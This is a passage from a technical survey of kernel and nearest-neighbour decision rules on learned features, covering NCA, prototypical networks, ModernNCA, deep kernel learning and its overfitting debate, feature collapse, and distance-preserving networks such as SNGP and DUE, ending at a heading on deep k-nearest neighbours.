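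More labels often helped more than a better kernel. Going from 500 to 1,000 labelled images raised the linear rule's accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 points on CIFAR-100. On EuroSAT, adding labels and using a better kernel helped about equally. These results come from one small network and small training sets, so they don't show how much a kernel would add to a stronger encoder with a million labels.

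A kernel rule can add far more when the target has little to do with what the extractor learned to separate. Martel and colleagues predicted numerical properties of sound from the features of CLAP, a network trained to match audio with text. They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On recorded speech, a linear rule predicted the amount of reverberation with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and kernel ridge regression reached 0.95. For the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength, the kernel rule reached 0.89 while the linear rule scored below −1.

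Martel and colleagues conclude that the features encode the spectral centroid along a curve. That may be part of the explanation, but a well-fitted linear rule should not do much worse than guessing the average, since setting its weights to zero gives that guess. A score below −1 suggests that training stopped too early. They trained the linear rule in small steps on targets of hundreds or thousands of hertz, but fitted the kernel rule exactly. When they expressed the same quantity in semitones, a logarithmic scale with much smaller numbers, the linear rule scored 0.75 and the kernel rule 0.87. The kernel rule's real advantage is probably closer to this gap of 0.12.

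### Neighbourhood components analysis

If the distances are a poor guide to the label, training can change them. The difficulty is that the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because moving a vector slightly usually leaves every decision as it was. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which Goldberger and colleagues introduced in 2004, gets round this by picking the neighbour at random. Training example $i$ picks example $j$ with probability

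$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l \ne i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_l\rVert^2}},$$

so close examples are likely choices and distant ones unlikely. The example can't pick itself. The probability that it picks a neighbour with its own label is

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} p_{ij} .$$

This changes smoothly when the vectors move. In the original method, $z_i = L x_i$, where $x_i$ is the raw input and $L$ is a matrix. Training adjusts $L$ to maximize the sum of all $p_i$. The system then keeps $L$ and the projected training examples, and classifies new inputs by an ordinary k-NN vote.

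The gradient is easiest to read from the loss $-\log p_i$, which most later methods use. Its derivative with respect to the squared distance between examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i} - p_{ij} \;\text{ if the labels match}, \qquad -p_{ij} \;\text{ if they differ}.$$

The first expression is never negative, so gradient descent pulls examples with matching labels together, and it pushes examples with different labels apart. The total pull and the total push both equal $1 - p_i$, so an example that already has the right neighbours has little effect.

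For example, suppose that the point (1, 0.9) is a training example with label A. Its chance of picking an A neighbour is only 0.16. The loss pushes it away from the two B points with strengths 0.41 and 0.42, and pulls it towards the A point at (2, 1) with strength 0.80 and towards the farther A point, at (3, 0.5), with strength only 0.03. The loss can therefore be low when each point has some close neighbours of its own class, and the position of the rest of that class hardly affects it, so a class can form several separate clusters.

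The original objective sums $p_i$ instead of $\log p_i$, which multiplies each example's gradient by $p_i$. Examples surrounded by the wrong class therefore barely influence training, even though they most need to move.

### The soft nearest neighbour loss

A matrix can only stretch, rotate and flatten the input space. Salakhutdinov and Hinton replaced it with a neural network in 2007. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, added a temperature $T$ to the resulting loss. They compute it over a batch of $b$ examples:

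$$\ell_{\text{sn}} = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2 / T}} .$$

With $T = 1$, each term is $-\log p_i$, computed within the batch. At a low temperature only the closest examples matter, but more distant ones contribute as it rises. The pulls and pushes are the same as before, but they now pass back through the network and change its weights. In a toy experiment, Frosst and colleagues started with two clusters per class and minimised the loss directly on the points' coordinates. The classes separated, but each class still had two clusters.

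A system trained with this loss can classify at test time either by a vote over a memory bank or with an ordinary linear head, which requires no stored examples.

### Prototypical networks

Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, need only one stored vector per class. They are meant for tasks where each new class comes with a handful of examples, and training imitates that situation. Each step draws a few classes and splits their examples into two groups. The network averages the feature vectors of the first group into one prototype $m_c$ per class, and then classifies the second group by distance to the prototypes:

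$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'}\rVert^2}} .$$

The loss is $-\log P$ of the correct class. Minimizing it pulls the example towards the prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the others, most strongly from those it might be confused with. Each prototype is an average of feature vectors, so the examples averaged into it move too. This draws the whole class towards one centre, whereas NCA allows a class to form several clusters.

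In the four-point example, the prototypes are (2.5, 0.75) for A and (0.95, 1.05) for B, and the query gets label B with a probability of 90%. After training, the system keeps the network and the prototypes. This saves a lot of memory, since a thousand classes need a thousand vectors however many training images there were. To add a class, the system averages the feature vectors of its examples. However, an average describes a class badly if its members form separate groups, because the prototype may then lie between the groups, where there are no examples.

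### Deep weighted averaging classifiers

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, kept all the examples and replaced the softmax layer of an ordinary network with the kernel-weighted average, using the same kernel $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ as in the example above. They did not need to tune the kernel's width, because the network can spread out its feature vectors or draw them together to suit a fixed width.

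Comparing each training example with all the others at every step would take too long, so the loss uses only the examples in the current batch. This makes it the soft nearest neighbour loss with $T = 1$. At test time, the average includes the whole training set. The system stores one short vector and a label for each training example, so the network has to process only the query.

Card and colleagues compared this classifier with a softmax network of the same size on nine datasets of images, text and tables. On eight of them, the accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the ninth, a table of forest cover types, the averaging classifier was 1.4 points less accurate. It took about 50% longer to train per pass through the data. Replacing the softmax layer thus reduced accuracy only slightly when the extractor was trained for the new rule, whereas neighbour votes on fixed encoders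 are often several points less accurate than softmax.

As with a neighbour vote, a user can check the examples behind a prediction. One dataset consists of question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow. For a question about Drupal menus, the three nearest training titles were all about Drupal, and each had a weight of 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. For a question about saving data from an editable part of a web page, the nearest titles had weights of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13 and came from three different categories, all of them wrong. The second list gives a user good reason to doubt the answer.

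A short list of examples doesn't always account for the prediction, though. The ten nearest examples gave the same decision as the full average on 98% of CIFAR-10 test images, but on 85% of the Stack Overflow titles and 77% of the forest data. In the last two datasets, many distant examples with small weights can together outweigh the few that a user would inspect.

### A vote that matched the trained head

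A network can also keep its usual head and add a distance-based loss. Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, with a network that sorts spectra of supernovae and other short-lived events in the sky into seven classes. The training objective includes a supervised contrastive loss, which is closely related to the soft nearest neighbour loss. The supervised contrastive loss averages a separate logarithm for each example with a matching label, so it pulls on all of them, not just the nearest.

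A k-NN vote with cosine distance and $k = 15$ reached 86.8% accuracy on the network's 192 features, and the trained head reached 86.6%. The difference is about seven of the 3,396 test spectra, so the two are equally good in practice.

This result supports the idea that such features suit a neighbour vote, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Sasli and colleagues split the *test* spectra into five parts and classified each part with the other four as the memory bank, so the bank contained no training spectra. Many objects have several spectra, so unless the split kept each object's spectra together, a query's nearest neighbour could be another spectrum of the same object. It is also unclear how much the contrastive loss contributed. In a separate set of runs, training without it changed the head's accuracy from 83.2% to 83.5%, but Sasli and colleagues give no k-NN result for that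 version.

### The revival of NCA for tables

Neural networks have long performed poorly on tables of numbers and categories, such as medical records. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, usually perform best. In *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024) started with NCA and updated it one piece at a time. They ranked the versions and an ordinary neural network by accuracy on 27 classification datasets (lower ranks are better).

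| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original NCA | 4.40 |
| + projection to more dimensions than the input | 3.71 |
| + stochastic gradient descent | 3.30 |
| + logarithm in the loss | 3.19 |
| + weighted average instead of a k-NN vote at test time | 2.96 |
| Ordinary neural network | 3.00 |

All the NCA versions in the table use a linear map, so better training and a softer decision rule were enough to match the neural network. The largest single gain came from allowing more dimensions. The extra dimensions do not let a linear map express any new distances, but Ye and colleagues think they make the training problem easier to solve.

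Their final model, ModernNCA, replaces the linear map with a neural network. Each training step compares the batch with only a random part of the training set, which saves time. Using 30% to 50% of the set gave better accuracy than using all of it, perhaps because the network can't rely on particular neighbours. At test time the model compares each query with every training example.

Across 300 datasets, a third of which involve predicting a number, ModernNCA did significantly better than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 114, worse on 105, and tied on 81. It beat a k-NN vote on the original columns on 79% of the datasets. It also won more often than it lost against TabR, an earlier and slower network that retrieves neighbours and passes them through further learned layers.

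Later tests were less favourable to ModernNCA. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players. With tuning and ensembling, ModernNCA scored 1435, close to the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 1446 but behind CatBoost at 1489 and the neural network RealMLP at 1569. On the usual Elo scale, the gap to CatBoost means that CatBoost wins about 58% of their pairings. ModernNCA also took about 8 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while CatBoost took 0.65. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its pretrained network, in a single pass, beats every other model on the benchmark's 51 datasets, including tuned ensembles.

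*MultiTab* (2025) notes that ModernNCA assumes that examples with similar labels form compact groups, and that it may do worse when distances in the learned space don't capture the structure of the target. Every other method in this section makes the same assumption.

### Mixing the classes on purpose

All the methods so far try to separate the classes. Frosst and colleagues found that doing the opposite in a network's hidden layers can be useful. They trained networks with an ordinary softmax output and added the soft nearest neighbour loss of each hidden layer with a *negative* weight:

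$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \sum_{\text{hidden layers}} \ell_{\text{sn}}, \qquad \alpha < 0 .$$

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, still forces the output to separate the classes. The second term reverses the pulls and pushes, so examples with different labels move closer together in the hidden layers and then group by properties that several classes share.

Accuracy rose slightly, from an average of 89.7% to 89.9% over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and from 98.8% to 99.2% over four runs on MNIST. An automatic search on CIFAR-10 that allowed either sign for $\alpha$ also produced large negative values.

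More surprisingly, mixing the classes in the hidden layers also helps detect unfamiliar inputs. If each class forms a pure cluster, an unfamiliar input that lands in or near one has neighbours that all share a label, so the prediction looks well supported even though the input belongs to no class. When the classes are mixed, a familiar input still has a typical number of neighbours from its predicted class, which can be estimated from held-out examples. An unfamiliar input tends to have fewer, so a low count suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

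Frosst and colleagues tested this with deep k-nearest neighbours, which scores each prediction by how far the labels of the input's nearest neighbours in the hidden layers support it. They attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers with adversarial examples of increasing strength. The support score tracked the falling accuracy more closely in the mixed networks than in the ordinary ones. They also gave CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on house numbers. The ordinary network placed the photographs among its digit classes and classified them confidently, whereas the mixed network put them in a separate cluster.

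The evidence for that last result is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are. Frosst and colleagues don't report what share of the photographs a detector would catch, and all their networks were small. The effect may also depend on the exact loss. When they instead used the triplet loss, which compares one matching and one non-matching example at a time, to mix the MNIST classes, the support scores did not improve.

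## Gaussian process decisions and deep kernel learning

A Gaussian process predicts with the same formula as kernel ridge regression and adds a variance, which grows as the query moves away from the training data. Deep kernel learning trains the feature extractor together with a Gaussian process, to combine a network's features with a measure of how unfamiliar each input is. Joint training can defeat both purposes, because the system can overfit more than an ordinary network and the extractor can map unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as familiar ones.

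### The predictive mean and variance

Let $g$ be the feature extractor and $\kappa$ an ordinary kernel, such as the Gaussian one. The deep kernel compares two inputs by their feature vectors:

$$\kappa_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = \kappa\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big).$$

A Gaussian process with this kernel treats the unknown scoring function as random. Before any data are observed, its values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero, and the kernel gives their covariances. Inputs with similar features therefore tend to have similar scores.

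Suppose that each training target is the function's value plus normal noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Conditioning on the vector of targets $t$ gives a normal distribution for the function's value at a query $x$, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} t, \qquad v(x) = \kappa_{\text{deep}}(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The mean equals the kernel ridge score with $\lambda = \sigma_n^2$, where $k_*$ holds the query's similarities to the training examples. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how informative the training examples are about the query.

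In the four-point example, with the settings used for kernel ridge regression, the Gaussian process gives the query at (1, 0.9) a mean of 0.86 and a variance of 0.09. It gives the query at (100, 90), which a plain vote labels without warning, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as with no data.

The formula for the variance does not include the targets, so a query with close neighbours gets a low variance even if its class is ambiguous, while a query unlike the training examples gets a high one. A softmax classifier can give both queries a fifty-fifty output. The Gaussian process can distinguish them, provided that the feature extractor keeps unfamiliar inputs away from the training examples.

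### Training the extractor through the kernel

The standard way to choose a Gaussian process's kernel width and noise level is to maximise the log marginal likelihood. This is the log of the probability density that the process assigns to the training targets before conditioning on them. For $N$ examples it is

$$\log p(t) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} t}_{\text{data fit}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac{1}{2} \log |K + \sigma_n^2 I|}_{\text{complexity penalty}} \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

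The data-fit term is low if the targets are improbable under the kernel, for example if two near-identical inputs have very different targets. The penalty contains the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is large for a kernel that allows many different functions. Such a kernel can fit almost any targets, but it spreads its probability over so many possible sets of targets that each gets little.

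In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) treat the network's weights as additional kernel parameters and train all the parameters together on the marginal likelihood. They compute the gradient of this objective with respect to each entry of the kernel matrix $K$ and backpropagate it through the network. They write that the marginal likelihood automatically calibrates the model's complexity, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation".

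They tested the method on regression datasets, the largest with two million examples. On Kin40k, which has 40,000 examples, the typical error was 0.34 for a Gaussian process with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, 0.11 for a network alone and 0.05 for the deep kernel. On a dataset of 5,875 Parkinson's recordings, however, the deep kernel did worse than a more flexible kernel without a network, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.00 to two decimals.

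The network and the Gaussian process do not have to be trained jointly from the start. One can train the network in the usual way, freeze it, and fit only the Gaussian process's own parameters to its features, using the marginal likelihood to set a handful of parameters instead of thousands or millions. One can also start from a trained network and then adjust all the parameters jointly.

### Why classification needs an approximation

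The formulas above are exact because the noise is normal, and combining normal distributions gives another normal distribution. Class labels are categories, so a classifier draws one random function per class from the process and uses softmax to turn their values into class probabilities. With softmax in place of normal noise, the distribution over functions given the labels has no closed form.

Kernel ridge regression gets round this by treating the labels as numbers, but its score is not a class probability. The usual alternative is variational inference, which replaces the true distribution over functions with a normal distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

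$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{labels} \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

Here $f$ stands for the random functions and $u$ for their values at a small set of learned inducing points, which also avoid the cubic-time computation of an exact fit. The first term increases as $q$ fits the labels better, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the process's starting distribution. To classify a query, the system draws samples of the class scores, applies softmax to each and averages the results. Only the sampling and softmax are repeated, so a query still needs just one pass through the network.

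### How joint training can overfit

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the claim that the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting. Their argument concerns kernels with an adjustable overall scale, called the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$, which almost all Gaussian processes have. Write the covariance matrix as $K + \sigma_n^2 I = \sigma_f^2 A$, with $A = \hat K + sI$, where $\hat K$ holds the correlations between examples and $s = \sigma_n^2/\sigma_f^2$ is the relative noise. Up to a constant, the objective is then

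$$\log p(t) = -\frac{N}{2}\log \sigma_f^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|A| - \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\, t^\top A^{-1} t .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives the best signal variance:

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\, t^\top A^{-1} t .$$

Substituting this value makes the data-fit term, the last one in the objective, equal to $-N/2$ regardless of the network's weights. The objective can therefore differ between two fully trained kernels only in the complexity penalty, which consists of $\tfrac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\log|A|$.

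Ober and colleagues argue that training can't reduce $\sigma_f^2$ much without harming the fit, so it mainly reduces $|A|$. This determinant shrinks as the rows of $A$ become more alike, which happens when examples become highly correlated. An ordinary kernel has only a few parameters that can increase these correlations, but a network has enough to correlate all the training points, including those that should be uncorrelated.

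On a toy problem with 200 points and one input variable, an ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel gave a jagged one that veered off wildly outside the data. A plain network with the same layers, trained on squared error, overfitted less than the deep kernel. The data-fit term settled near −100 in all five runs, as the theory predicts for 200 points. The learned correlations were close to one across the whole input range, and were higher in runs with higher marginal likelihoods.

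### Experiments on tables and images

Ober and colleagues then compared the methods on five standard tabular regression datasets. The table gives the average log-likelihood of held-out targets, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the true values. "Full" means that each training step used all the data, and "minibatch" means that each step used 32 or 100 examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary process | Network, full | Deep kernel, full | Deep kernel, minibatch |
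|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40k | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel did worse than the network on Energy, Power and Protein and better on the other two. On Boston it fitted the training targets almost perfectly but had a higher test error than the ordinary Gaussian process. The network scored −132 on Boston because its noise level came from its tiny training errors, so it gave almost no probability to anything but its own prediction.

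Minibatches improved the deep kernel's test result on all five datasets. On four of them, minibatches also lowered the training objective, so a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions. Ober and colleagues conclude that the random noise of minibatch training, rather than the complexity penalty, protects deep kernels from overfitting.

The full-batch and minibatch versions differed in more than batch size. On Boston and Energy, the full-batch version used the exact Gaussian process, while the minibatch version used an approximation with 100 inducing points. On the larger datasets, both used 1,000 inducing points, but full-batch training stopped after at most 8,000 steps, far fewer than the minibatch version took. This probably explains why Kin40k is the exception. On Power and Protein, full-batch training overfitted more despite taking fewer steps, which strengthens the case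 against it.

For classification, Ober and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a small residual network with ten features. Training the deep kernel from scratch gave an accuracy of only 63%, against 79% for softmax. Starting from the trained network, all the versions reached 78% or 79% but differed in test log-likelihood:

| Decision rule | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, network trained further | −2.30 | −2.88 |
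| Gaussian process, network frozen | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| Gaussian process, network trained jointly | −1.13 | −1.45 |

Joint training and a frozen network did equally well at the smaller batch size, but joint training did clearly worse at the larger one, although it had the higher training objective. These results support the warning about joint training. But the larger batches hurt the softmax network even more, so the results don't support the further claim that deep kernels depend more on minibatch noise than ordinary networks do. Both Gaussian process versions also gave the true labels more probability than softmax did.

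Ober and colleagues ran the same comparison on predicting age from 23,708 photographs of faces. The ranking of frozen and joint training again reversed as the batches grew, but with three runs per method, the standard errors are too large to tell which method was better.

### The 2025 reply, tested on two points

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept that deep kernels can overfit but reject the derivation. The best signal variance is not a constant, since it depends on the network's weights and on the targets. Substituting its formula into the objective gives, up to a constant,

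$$-\frac{N}{2}\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\, t^\top A^{-1} t\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\log|A| .$$

The first term contains the targets, so it is still a measure of data fit. They add that the original argument would apply to any popular kernel. An ordinary Gaussian kernel could shrink the determinant by becoming very wide, but standard Gaussian processes don't fit nearly straight lines to everything, as they would if this always helped.

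Two training points are enough to test both arguments. Let $r$ be the correlation between them and $s$ the relative noise, so that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1+s & r \\ r & 1+s \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix multiplies the vector $(1, 1)$ by $1+s+r$ and the vector $(1, -1)$ by $1+s-r$. Its determinant is the product of the two factors. If both points have the target 1, the best signal variance is $1/(1+s+r)$, and the objective becomes

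$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s+r}{1+s-r} .$$

If the targets are 1 and −1, the best signal variance is $1/(1+s-r)$, and the objective is the same expression with a minus sign. In both cases the objective is zero for uncorrelated points. The following values are for $s = 0.01$ and $r = 0.99$, when the extractor has almost merged the two points.

| | Targets (1, 1) | Targets (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best signal variance | 0.5 | 50 |
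| Contribution of the signal variance | 0.69 | −3.91 |
| Contribution of the determinant | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Objective | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Merging points improves the determinant term of the training objective by the same amount whatever their targets are, which is the effect that Ober and colleagues describe. The signal variance supplies the term that Wilson and colleagues restore. Because of this term, merging improves the overall objective when the points have equal targets and worsens it when they have opposite ones.

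The reply therefore corrects the derivation, but the overfitting remains. Widening an ordinary kernel affects all pairs at once, so the objective penalises it for every pair with different targets, which is why standard Gaussian processes don't end up as straight lines. A deep kernel can merge some pairs without merging the rest. If its network is flexible enough, it can draw together training examples that share a label only by chance or by mistake, and this improves the objective as much as merging two images that really show cats.

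The near-perfect correlations in the toy problem don't necessarily contradict the two-point result, even though the toy problem's targets varied. With many points, the extractor can line them up in order of their targets, so that every correlation is close to one while a gently sloping function still passes through all the targets, including their noise. This is probably what happened, although the published correlation curves don't prove it.

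The reply reports no new experiments but points to many successful applications, including some with small datasets and full batches. It argues that the best training procedure depends on the network and the data. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results, where freezing the network was safer at one batch size and made no difference at the other.

### Feature collapse

Merging training examples of the same class isn't harmful in itself, and prototypical networks do much the same on purpose, but it becomes dangerous when other inputs end up in the same place. Feature collapse is the mapping of distinct inputs to nearly the same feature vector. If an extractor maps an unfamiliar input to (1, 0.9) in the four-point example, the Gaussian process gives it the same low variance as a familiar input.

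van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the effect with two classes of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty region landed among the training data of one class.

They argue that the deep kernel objective causes this directly, because mapping data points close together can raise the marginal likelihood without limit. Their proof relies on the argument by Ober and colleagues and needs the same correction, since the gain is unlimited only if the merged points have compatible targets. In classification the gain is always limited, because the marginal likelihood of a set of class labels is a probability and can't exceed one. A weaker explanation is enough: training favours discarding differences within a class, and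 nothing in it favours preserving the differences that would set an unseen kind of input apart.

The main test used CIFAR-10 classifiers and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The score was how often a random SVHN image got a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, where 0.5 is chance. One earlier form of deep kernel learning scored 0.498 and another 0.876, even though both classified CIFAR-10 with over 93% accuracy. With a constrained extractor, the scores rose to 0.959 and 0.958.

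The constraint accounts for only part of the improvement, because the unconstrained versions used VGG-19, an older convolutional network, while the constrained ones used a wide residual network. That residual network scored 0.932 with an ordinary softmax output and no constraint.

### Networks that preserve distances

The constraint in question limits how far the extractor may stretch or shrink distances. A function is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

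$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the features of distinct inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps the features from changing sharply when the input barely changes.

Residual networks offer a simple way to get both. Each block computes $x + h(x)$, the input plus a learned correction. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in the input, with $\alpha < 1$, it can't cancel the input's own change. The block then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by rescaling each weight matrix whenever its largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen bound.

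This guarantee weakens as blocks are added, because their lower bounds multiply. In their experiments with points in a plane, van Amersfoort and colleagues used four blocks with $\alpha = 0.95$. The lower bound for the whole network is $0.05^4$, so distances could in theory shrink to about six millionths of their original size.

Image networks usually have no guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that limits above one tend to work better, although they break the lower bound. van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a limit of 3, the lowest that preserved accuracy, and *probly* (2026) uses 6. Layers that reduce an image's resolution also break the lower bound because they discard information.

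The best-known system of this kind is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It applies spectral normalisation to a residual network and replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the prediction step. The system first turns the feature vector $z$ into a longer vector

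$$\phi = \cos(Wz + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. Inner products between such vectors approximate a Gaussian kernel. A trained matrix $B$ then gives the mean class scores $B\phi$, and every class score has the same variance,

$$\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + I)^{-1}\phi ,$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the random-feature vectors of the training examples. *probly* uses 1,024 random features. To get class probabilities, the system can average softmax outputs over samples or, as Liu and colleagues do by default, rescale the mean scores according to the variance. With the same variance for every class, rescaling lowers the confidence on unfamiliar inputs but never changes the predicted label.

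van Amersfoort and colleagues' own system, called DUE, uses inducing points instead of random features. Their objection to random features is that the uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has a fixed size and grows with every training example, so its inverse shrinks and takes the variance with it, even far from the data. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was wide with a thousand training points and had almost disappeared with a million, while DUE's barely changed.

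With the wide residual network, DUE scored 0.958 on the house-number test and SNGP scored 0.940. An ensemble of five separately trained networks scored 0.967 but required five times the computation. DUE needed only ten inducing points on CIFAR-10 and took about 3% longer to train than softmax. Its accuracy was 95.6%, slightly below the 96.2% for softmax.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether preserving distances causes the improvement, though only for regression. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from a known process, so they could calculate how much uncertainty a model should have at each input because of limited data or a poor fit. The rank correlation between the model's estimate and this true value was 0.65 for a version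 of SNGP and 0.38 for standard deep kernel learning.

Those two methods also differ in their Gaussian process layers, so Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation to eight other neural methods, with strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as a control. Spectral normalisation made every network preserve distances better, while weight decay barely helped. For the four methods that read their uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation between uncertainty and the truth by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay produced at most half that increase. Ensembles did not improve, since their uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks.

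A network that preserves distances also inherits the faults of the distance it preserves. For images, this is usually the distance between pixels, which is a poor guide to content, as the one-pixel shift in the first section showed. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises this problem for high-dimensional data in general. Wizgall and colleagues found a related limit with tabular data. They trained models on white wines and tested whether the models' uncertainty could identify red ones. SNGP scored 0.976 on all the wines, but only 0.547 when the red wines lay no farther from the training data than the white test wines did. A separate classifier trained on both kinds still detected the red wines' unusual combinations of properties, with a score of 0.954.

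Preserving distances also conflicts with classification itself. *ConflictGuide* (2026) describes how, in SNGP, compressing each class improves the separation between classes but distorts the local distances on which the Gaussian process relies. Tightening the limit protects these distances but lowers accuracy, and loosening it has the opposite effect.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a tight upper limit can itself increase collapse, because it concentrates the features around their average. This is true of absolute distances, but a narrower kernel can compensate if all distances shrink by the same factor, so only uneven shrinking hides unfamiliar inputs.

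### Other ways to train a deep kernel

Weight decay is a weak remedy because of the same compensation. Ober (2022) points out in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* that smaller weights shrink the feature space, and the Gaussian process shortens its kernel width to match. Wilson and colleagues still consider weight decay reasonable, and *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) recommends minibatches with additional regularisation.

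Freezing a pretrained extractor removes most of the opportunity to overfit, since maximising the marginal likelihood can no longer move the training points individually. It doesn't repair a collapse that happened during pretraining. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, reduced that risk by changing the pretraining. They trained an extractor on 490 artificial tasks derived from a theory of the retina. In each task they fitted the Gaussian process to one part of the data and updated the extractor according to the process's predictions on another part. They then froze the extractor and predicted the responses of 86 mouse neurons to natural images. Both the predictions and the uncertainties were better than those of a Gaussian process on raw pixels.

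A similar idea underlies the conditional marginal likelihood. It scores the model on how well it predicts the later targets after conditioning on the first $m$:

$$\log p(t_{m+1}, \dots, t_N \mid t_1, \dots, t_m) = \log p(t_1, \dots, t_N) - \log p(t_1, \dots, t_m) .$$

The ordinary marginal likelihood also measures how well the process predicts the first few targets from almost no data, which matters little for a model that will be trained on all of them. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) reports that the conditional version gives better deep kernels, especially on small datasets, but can still overfit. Ober objects that these experiments stopped after 100 training steps, which in his experience is far too few to show the eventual result of training with either objective. The conditional version also requires choosing $m$.

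The most thorough remedy is a fully Bayesian treatment, which doesn't choose a single best set of weights but averages the predictions of many sets, in proportion to how well each explains the data. A set that fits the training targets by a lucky arrangement of the points then has little influence, because most sets that explain the data almost as well make different predictions elsewhere. When Ober and colleagues applied this treatment to their toy problem using a standard sampling method, the jagged fit disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data became even wider than that of an ordinary Gaussian process.

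That sampler is too slow for large datasets, so for the image tasks they used a faster one that works with minibatches. On the face photographs, the deep kernel's test error fell from 0.38 to 0.16, measured in standard deviations of age. On CIFAR-10, the log-likelihood improved only slightly, from −1.13 to −1.11, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. The sampler kept 50 sets of network weights, so each prediction takes 50 passes through the network, whereas deep kernel learning was originally appealing because it needed only one.

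## Deep k-nearest neighbours, which check every layer

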